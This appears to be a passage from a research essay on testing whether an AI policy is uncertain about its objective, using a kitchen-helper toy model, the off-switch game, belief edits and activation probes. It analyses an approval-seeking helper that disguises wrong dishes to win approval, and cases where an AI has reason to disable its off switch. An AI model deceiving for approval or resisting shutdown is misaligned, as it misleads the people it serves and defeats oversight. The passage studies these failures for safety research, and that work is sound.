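Suppose signs on the kitchen wall show how reliable the partner is and whether A is the goal in half or a third of the episodes. Training uses only two of the four pairings. The table gives the correct probability of A after two lefts.

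| How common A is | Partner's β | In training? | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 3 | Yes | 0.80 |
| Half | 1 | Yes | 0.85 |
| Half | 3 | No | 0.89 |
| One third | 1 | No | 0.75 |

Both new values lie outside the range of the trained ones, so a helper that reused or averaged its trained responses would respond incorrectly. If the reward for asking is 0.75, the threshold for serving is 0.875, and the helper should serve A only when A is common and the partner is reliable, a combination it has never encountered.

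People only partly pass this kind of test. Lin, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Are we really Bayesian?*, had people guess where a coin had landed in a pond from five scattered splashes, after learning how accurate the thrower was. They then introduced new pairings of thrower and splash pattern. Their transfer score divides the change in a person's weighting of the evidence by the change that Bayes' rule would predict from that person's own estimates, so 1 is perfect transfer and 0 is none. People who had learned about two throwers one after the other averaged 0.59, and those who had learned about both at once averaged 0.46, but the difference was not statistically significant. In another experiment, people did better with splash patterns inside the range they had trained on than outside it, but fell short of the Bayesian answer in both. Since people score around 0.5, it would be odd to deny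 that a helper has beliefs only because it scored 0.5 too.

### Two helpers with the same posterior

Even if the helper has a belief about which dish its partner wants, that doesn't show that its own objective is to help the partner get it. Poker players and con artists also have beliefs about what other people want. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that more true beliefs would help a model whether it was trying to tell the truth or to deceive.

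Compare two helpers that hold the same posterior $b$. The goal helper chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_g b(g)\,U_g(a),$$

where $U_g(a)$ is how good the action is for a partner who wants $g$. The approval helper maximises

$$\sum_g b(g)\,V_g(a),$$

where $V_g(a)$ is the approval it can expect from that partner. In training, the partner tasted every dish and then approved (+1) or disapproved (−1), and asking earned 0.8 on both scales. Approval therefore came exactly when the dish was right, and $V_g(a)=U_g(a)$ for every goal and every available action.

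On the training distribution, the two sums are the same function of $b$. Both helpers earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour either one. Both need the same posterior. A probe would find it equally well in either helper, and its geometry could be the same in both. Belief edits can't separate the helpers either. Raising A from 0.60 to 0.95 makes both switch from asking to serving, and any other edit also changes both sums by the same amount. More careful probing would not help, because the helpers differ in how they use the belief in situations that training never included.

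Now suppose the partner judges dishes by sight, and the helper has a garnish that makes any dish look like the one the partner wants. The partner approves the dish at once and finds out later whether it was right. The table gives the expected payoffs for a belief of (0.60, 0.40, 0).

| Action | Goal helper | Approval helper |
|---|---|---|
| Serve A plainly | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Serve A with the garnish | 0.2 | 1.0 |

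The goal helper asks and the approval helper uses the garnish. Belief edits do separate them here. If the experimenter raises each helper's belief that the partner wants A to 0.95, the goal helper should stop asking and serve A, but the approval helper should still use the garnish. Its choice no longer depends on its belief, because a disguised dish wins approval whatever the partner wanted.

The gap between approval and benefit also occurs outside this artificial example. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe human approval, the signal used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, as an imperfect and often problematic proxy that tends to neglect a decision's later effects.

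The approval helper is certain of its objective, which is approval, and its partner's goal is a fact that affects how to get it. The goal helper also has a fixed objective, which is to give its partner what the partner wants. Similarly, in the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot's goal is to maximise the human's utility without knowing what that utility is. Such a helper is "uncertain about its own objective" in the specific sense that the unknown quantity determines which outcomes it counts as good. For the approval helper, the unknown quantity only determines which actions lead to an outcome already known to be good.

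### The off-switch calculation

If a policy is uncertain in this sense, the uncertainty should affect when it lets someone stop it. In the off-switch game, acting at once is worth an unknown amount $U$ to the human, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot announces its plan and waits, a human who knows $U$ allows the action when it is positive and otherwise stops it, so waiting is worth the average of $\max(U, 0)$. The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

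$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0).$$

Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. Waiting yields 0.6 on average, because the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so the advantage of waiting is 0.4. For a general probability $p$ that the action is good, the advantage is the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$, which approaches zero as the robot becomes certain that the action is good or that it is bad. At $p = 0.99$ the advantage is only 0.01, and a small delay would outweigh it.

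If the human's decision is right with probability $r$, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

$$pr-(1-p)(1-r)=p+r-1.$$

This exceeds the value of acting, $2p-1$, exactly when $r > p$. If the robot thinks its action is more likely good than bad, it should wait for a human only if the human's judgement is more reliable than the robot's confidence.

| Probability the action is good | Act | Wait for a human who is always right | Wait for a human who is right 80% of the time |
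|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that the human's decision must depend on $U$. If a coin toss replaces the human, waiting can't beat the better of acting and switching off. They also recall the standard result that an agent unable to learn more about its reward behaves exactly the same if its range of possible rewards is replaced by their average. A robot that gives the action a 60 per cent chance of being good would then act just like one that is sure the action is worth 0.2. Uncertainty about the objective therefore affects behaviour only where the policy could learn more about it, so a test has to include an opportunity to learn.

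Later work adds conditions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot has less reason to let itself be switched off if it is too certain and knows the human is irrational, and that a robot that is too uncertain waits so often that it is useless. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. A rational AI in this game always defers to a better-informed human and never to a less informed one, so even an AI helping a perfectly rational human can have a reason to disable its off switch.

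### Editing the uncertainty and keeping the best guess

The calculation suggests a test for the kitchen helper. The helper announces that it will serve dish A, then either serves it or waits for the partner to decide whether to stop the helper. A right dish is worth +1, a wrong one −1, and no dish 0. The experimenter edits the helper's belief to vary the probability of A, keeping A more likely than B and assigning the remaining probability to B. The experimenter also varies how often the partner's decision is right, provided that this rate varied in training and the helper can observe it.

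| Partner's decision is right | A at 0.60 | A at 0.75 | A at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | Serve | Serve | Serve |
| 70% of the time | Wait | Serve | Serve |
| 85% of the time | Wait | Wait | Serve |
| Always | Wait | Wait | Wait |

The best guess is A in every cell, so the edits would not change the behavior of a helper that stored only its best guess. A helper that waited whenever it was uncertain would also wait in the top row, where the partner's decision is no better than chance. Only a helper that weighs its own uncertainty against the partner's reliability should reproduce the diagonal boundary.

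The helper shouldn't respond to doubt by shutting itself down either. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as a special case of the assistance game by attaching a shutdown instruction to each act. It requires that the agent neither block the shutdown mechanism nor force its activation, and that it otherwise pursue its objectives effectively. In the kitchen, a helper that switched itself off at 0.60 would get 0, whereas even serving A is worth 0.2.

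A second set of edits tests information-seeking. Suppose the helper can't wait for a decision but can ask whether the partner wants B, which reduces its reward by 0.5. With a belief of (0.60, 0.40, 0), the answer reveals the partner's goal, so asking yields an expected reward of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, compared with 0.2 for serving A at once. With (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), a "no" still leaves C possible. The answer is "yes" in a fifth of cases, and the helper correctly serves B. In the rest it serves A, which is right three times in four. The expected reward is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 before the reduction and 0.1 after it. This is less than the 0.2 for serving A at once, so the helper should not ask.

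Both beliefs have the same best guess, with the same probability. The second has higher entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty (1.37 bits against 0.97). A policy that asked more questions whenever a general signal of uncertainty was high would therefore ask more under the second belief, when it should ask more under the first.

The experimenter also needs a control for ordinary factual doubt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that knows the human's utility function exactly may still choose a disastrous action because it lacks some crucial fact about the world. A helper that is sure its partner wants A, but unsure whether the oven works, should also wait for a partner who has checked. The experimenter should therefore keep the state of the oven fixed and known to the helper throughout the test. As another control, the experimenter can edit the helper's belief about something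 irrelevant, such as which door the partner will leave by. This edit should not affect whether the helper waits or asks.

### What a successful test would leave open

The approval helper would pass all of these tests. It avoids disapproval when the partner stops a wrong dish, so its incentive to wait is numerically the same as the goal helper's.

A helper could also value deference for its own sake. Suppose training rewarded it directly for waiting in the cells where the table says "wait", perhaps because its raters liked caution. It could then reproduce the whole table without caring which dish its partner gets. The experimenter could test for this by leaving the partner's order slip on the counter, where the helper can read it at no penalty. The goal helper should read it, because with a belief of 0.60 and a partner who is right 85 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 0.45 and knowing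 the order is worth 1. A helper rewarded for waiting when in doubt would do better not to read the slip, because knowing the order would remove its chance to earn that reward.

A helper might read the slip, refuse the garnish and still have a different fixed objective that agrees with the partner's goal in every situation tried so far. The theorem of McGregor and colleagues guarantees that such an objective exists for any deterministic policy, although it may be extremely contrived.

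Real uncertainty about the objective doesn't guarantee a good outcome either, because the helper may not be considering the right goal. Suppose the kitchen again offers dish D, which also starts on the left, but the helper considers only A, B and C. A partner who wants D goes left four times, and the helper gives A a probability of 0.91. Waiting carries a penalty of 0.05, less than its advantage of 0.09, so the helper announces A and waits, and the partner stops it. The helper now rules out A, and by Bayes' rule the probability of B rises from 0.09 to over 0.99. The advantage of waiting is now smaller than the penalty, so the helper serves B, which the partner doesn't want, with more confidence than it had in A before the correction.

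Every step of that inference is correct given the list. If the experimenter computes the reference from the same three dishes, the helper will match it perfectly. If D had been on the list and as common as the others, its probability after the correction would have been 0.91. One warning sign is that four lefts followed by a refusal of A happen only about 2 per cent of the time if the partner wants A, B or C. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac remark that a robot would typically lose confidence and choose not to act if it observed actions that were unlikely under every listed goal, though they exclude such cases from their analysis. An experimenter can test for this by including partners with unlisted goals. The reference could also include a goal called "something else", but then someone has to decide how a partner with such a goal would behave.

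A full list of possible goals does not solve the problem if the helper starts out too confident. The literal-minded robot in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game is uncertain about its objective and updates by Bayes' rule. But it may build the wrong shape whatever the human does, and they call its strategy incorrigible in the short term.

The helper may also rely on its belief only in familiar settings. The edits might work as predicted every time in the training kitchens, while in a new kitchen the helper falls back on a habit, such as serving whatever is nearest. Such habits can be arbitrary, as with the CoinRun agents that asked for help at ledges. The uniformity requirement therefore applies to use as well as to decoding, and the experimenter should repeat the edits in kitchens that differ from the training ones.

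### Reading an agent's own goal from its activations

Finding the policy's own objective inside the network would be simpler, but the closest attempts decode something narrower. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* studied gpt-oss-20b as it moved through small grids toward a goal square. Nonlinear probes on its activations reconstructed a rough map of each grid, with the goal square usually at or near its true position. About 83 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map, including 58 per cent of those that were mistakes on the real grid. This suggests that many of its errors came from an inaccurate map of the grid rather than a different goal.

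The decoded goal was a place the prompt had told the model to reach. A probe can find that place in the activations of any model that has read the prompt, whether or not the model is trying to get there. In the same study, the model was also drawn to keys, which the prompt hadn't told it to collect. When a grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves in those grids were toward the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from games that keys are worth collecting. A probe for the goal square would have missed this attraction, because a probe measures only the quantity its designer chose.

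The two kitchen helpers present a harder problem. The experimenter needs labelled examples of each objective to fit a probe that distinguishes "wants the right dish" from "wants approval", but both objectives favoured the same behaviour throughout training. The experimenter could train some helpers of each kind, using kitchens with and without the garnish, and look for a consistent difference in their activations. However, each network arranges its activations differently, and any difference might come from the kitchens rather than the objectives. It would be safer to use such a probe to choose further behavioural tests than to treat its output as the answer.

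### Whether a functional match is enough

One could object that these requirements are too strong. If a policy updates like a Bayesian, waits when waiting helps, seeks the right information and does not deceive its partner, across enough situations, then perhaps that is all "uncertain about its objective" could mean. McGregor and colleagues take a related view of agency. They treat goals and beliefs as descriptions that an observer may adopt, and set aside whether a system is "truly" an agent. Herrmann and Levinstein also judge a candidate belief partly by how useful it is to describe the system that way.

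This seems right as a definition. If two policies behaved identically in every possible situation, including after every edit to their beliefs, it is hard to see what further fact could make only one of them uncertain about its objective, or why anyone should care. The contrived objectives that McGregor and colleagues construct also stop being a problem here. If "it wants to do exactly what it does" predicts nothing that the simpler description doesn't, we can ignore it, although McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot yet rank one description above another.

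But the two kitchen helpers still differ under a functional definition of objective uncertainty. They behave the same on the training distribution, after belief edits and in the deference test, and differently as soon as a garnish is available. Someone who accepts the definition should conclude that the earlier tests didn't cover enough situations. Any judgment that two policies are equivalent then depends on how many situations are enough, and we can't determine that from the definition.

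That question is partly empirical. An experimenter could train a few hundred helpers in the same kitchen from different random starting weights, keep those that pass the deference test, and then give each one a garnish, an order slip and a partner with an unlisted goal. If nearly all of them left the garnish alone and read the slip, the deference test would be good evidence about other helpers trained in the same way. If half of them used the garnish, passing would be very weak evidence. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment. Its result would apply only to helpers of similar ability, because a helper that can't work out what a garnish is for will leave it alone whatever its objective.
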